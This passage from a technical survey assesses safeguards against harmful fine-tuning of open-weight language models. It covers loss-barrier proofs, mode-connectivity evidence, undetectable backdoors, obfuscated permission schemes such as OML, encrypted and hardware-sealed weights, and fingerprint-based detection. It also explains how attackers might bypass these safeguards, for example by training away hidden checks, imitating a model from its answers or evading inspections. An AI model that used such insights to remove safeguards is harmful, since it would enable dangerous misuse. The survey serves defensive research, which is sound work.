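Distance weights all directions equally, although some routes may require far more of an attacker's resources than others. A barrier argument can account for this difference. Let $S$ be a set of models that contains the released one but no model that is both harmful and useful. Every successful attack must leave $S$. If every permitted path out of $S$ requires more resources than the budget allows, every attack within the budget fails, no matter how many harmful models lie outside $S$.

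One way to prove this is to find a function $V$ that measures progress towards the exit. It is zero at the released model and at least 1 everywhere outside $S$. For every permitted update that starts inside $S$, it must satisfy

$$V(\theta_{t+1}) - V(\theta_t) \le \frac{c_t}{B}.$$

Along a path that leaves $S$, the changes in $V$ add up to at least 1, so the costs add up to at least $B$. In the 200-update example, $V$ is the distance from the released weights, divided by 0.2. Each update has a cost of 1, and $B$ is 200.

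It is tempting to use a hill in the loss as the barrier, but a hill is not enough. Suppose the harmful loss depends on one weight $w$:

$$L_h(w) = 16\,w^2(1-w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w).$$

The model starts at $w = 0$ with a loss of 0.5. Between there and $w = 1$, where the loss is zero, the loss rises above 1.25. Gradient descent with small steps gets stuck at about $w = 0.016$. But the gradient at the start is $-0.5$, so a single step with a learning rate of 2 lands on $w = 1$.

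Adding weights can also create a path along which the loss never rises. If a second weight $v$ multiplies the first term by $(1-v)^2$, the attacker can raise $v$ from 0 to 1 while $w$ is still zero, which leaves the loss at 0.5. Moving $w$ to 1 then lowers the loss throughout the move. For a language model, a proof would have to rule out such paths in billions of dimensions.

Nobody has supplied the main parts of this argument for a language model. The argument needs a safe set, with a proof that covers every harmful request, not just a sample. It also needs a limit on progress per unit of attacker effort that holds at every model an attack could pass through, including under rescaling, added layers and unfamiliar data. In their paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues analyse how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, but their theorem gives a number of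 steps that is enough for the attacker to succeed. To prove resistance, they suggest combining limits on that response with limits on the step size and on how the response changes during training. They leave open whether barriers in the loss could help.

### Low-loss paths between models

Research on mode connectivity gives some idea of how common barriers are. A mode is a well-trained model, and two modes are connected if a continuous path of models with low loss joins them. A common way to look for such a path is to fix the two ends, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and train a third point $\theta_M$ so that the loss stays low along the curve

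$$u^2\,\theta_A + 2ut\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B, \qquad u = 1 - t,$$

as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. A straight line is a stricter test. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the midpoint of a straight line between two models often has a much higher loss than either end.

Curved paths that keep ordinary loss low seem to be common between trained models. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) introduced a method for finding them that works on a broader range of architectures than earlier methods. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied this method to pairs of small models that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Accuracy stayed above 99.85 per cent along the path, and ten repeats gave similar results. The claim that all the good models form a single connected region is still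 a conjecture.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, found low-loss paths between versions of GPT-2, an early language model, even when the versions came from different optimisers. They also proved that in a wide enough two-layer network, the perfect solutions that fit a given optimiser's built-in bias form one connected set. In a narrow two-layer network, however, the optimisers AdamW and Muon can reach solutions in separate regions, where every path between them passes through higher loss. So it is possible to prove that a barrier exists, but the example is tiny, and extra width removes barriers between solutions that fit the same optimiser's bias.

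A safeguard needs a barrier that involves harm as well as ability. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, come closest. They looked for paths between two unlearned models that keep the loss low on data the model should retain and high on data it should forget, and they often found them. On their measures of forgetting, the largest barrier was 3.0 when the two models differed only in their random seeds, and 8.8 when just one of them had trained with a curriculum, which presents examples in a deliberate order. They infer that the second pair probably lies in separate regions, but their curves have at most one trained point, and a more flexible path might avoid the barrier.

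Cheng and Amiri also found smaller barriers in larger models. When the models had to forget 1 per cent of the data, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 with 1 billion weights to 7.5 with 8 billion. This is discouraging for arguments that rely on barriers, although unlearning was also poorer where the paths were smoother.

The same path can have a barrier for one property and not for another. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, connected an ordinary image classifier by a path to one trained to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary loss stayed low along the path, but loss on adversarial examples rose to a peak between the two models. They trained the path on ordinary loss alone, so a different path might have avoided that peak.

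The results on ordinary loss weaken the case for self-destruction defences, because they suggest that a path to a harmful model need not pass through a broken one. None of these studies tested that directly by looking for a path between a SEAM model and a harmful version of it. Finding such a path would not show how hard an attack is, because the search starts from both models, and an attacker who already has the harmful one does not need a path to it. A failed search would not prove that there is a barrier.

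### Guarantees from cryptography and hardware

Other proposals rely on hard computational problems or trusted hardware instead of the shape of the loss. Cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still runs but its workings are hard to understand. One version, indistinguishability obfuscation, ensures that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function.

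In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a setting where someone alters a program so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen secret input and almost nowhere else. A defender who has the program's full description then receives an input and has to decide whether it is the secret one. They show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method works for all programs of moderate size. Complete access to a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that anyone can work out everything the model does.

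But hiding a safeguard does not make it permanent. Christiano and colleagues describe earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and others, who built backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The same researchers showed that a defender can still remove such a backdoor from a sufficiently smooth model. Similarly, an attacker might train away a hidden safeguard without finding it.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, applies these ideas to distributing models. Users run the model on their own machines but need the owner's permission for each input. The user sends the owner a code derived from the input, the owner returns a permission made with a secret key, and the model gives good answers only when it receives a valid permission with the input. The permission check has to be so entangled with the rest of the computation that removing it ruins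 the model, because anyone with the weights could delete a simple check at the start.

Three theorems set out what is possible. First, no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. Second, a secure scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the type of model in question and nobody can forge permissions. Third, an attacker can learn to imitate the model from permitted answers. The number of answers that suffices grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, so halving the error roughly quadruples that number. The owner therefore has to cap queries, but the theorem does not specify its constants, so it does not determine where the cap should be.

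These security definitions are mainly about copying. An attacker wins by producing a free-standing model that matches the original on new inputs, so someone who trained the released file into a model that was worse overall but good at one dangerous task would not count as having broken the scheme. The permission step is also a problem, because the owner cannot tell whether a request is harmful unless the code reveals the input, and revealing it takes away the privacy that running the model locally should provide.

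Nobody can yet run indistinguishability obfuscation on a large language model. Ordinary software obfuscation takes little extra computation, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it has no provable security. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, is provably secure under standard assumptions. The user's machine runs the model without being able to read the weights or the answer, and the owner decrypts the result. Cheng and colleagues estimate that this makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so a word that normally takes 0.02 seconds would take between 20 seconds and 33 minutes.

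Hardware protection is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to inspect. The developer distributes encrypted weights, and the chip first proves which program it is running (remote attestation). The program decrypts the weights inside the sealed area only after checking the user's permission. This assumes that the manufacturer built the chip correctly and that nobody can infer its secrets from side channels such as timing or power use. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for models with billions of weights because GPUs with this feature were not commercially available. That assessment may now be out of date.

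OML 1.0, the scheme they built themselves, detects unauthorised use instead of preventing it. They train secret question-and-answer pairs into the model, and inspectors later put the secret questions to public services. A host who fails to report a share $\alpha$ of its queries escapes $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. With 10 per cent unreported and 50 checks, the chance of escape is about 0.5 per cent. This could help enforce a licence against a company with a public service, but it cannot catch an attacker who runs the model in private.

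The stronger of these schemes also take away much of what makes open weights useful. With encryption or a sealed chip, users cannot inspect the weights or fine-tune them freely, and they need the owner's permission to use the model. This is closer to a closed model that runs on the customer's machine. OML 1.0 leaves the weights readable and trainable, so it does nothing to stop harmful fine-tuning.
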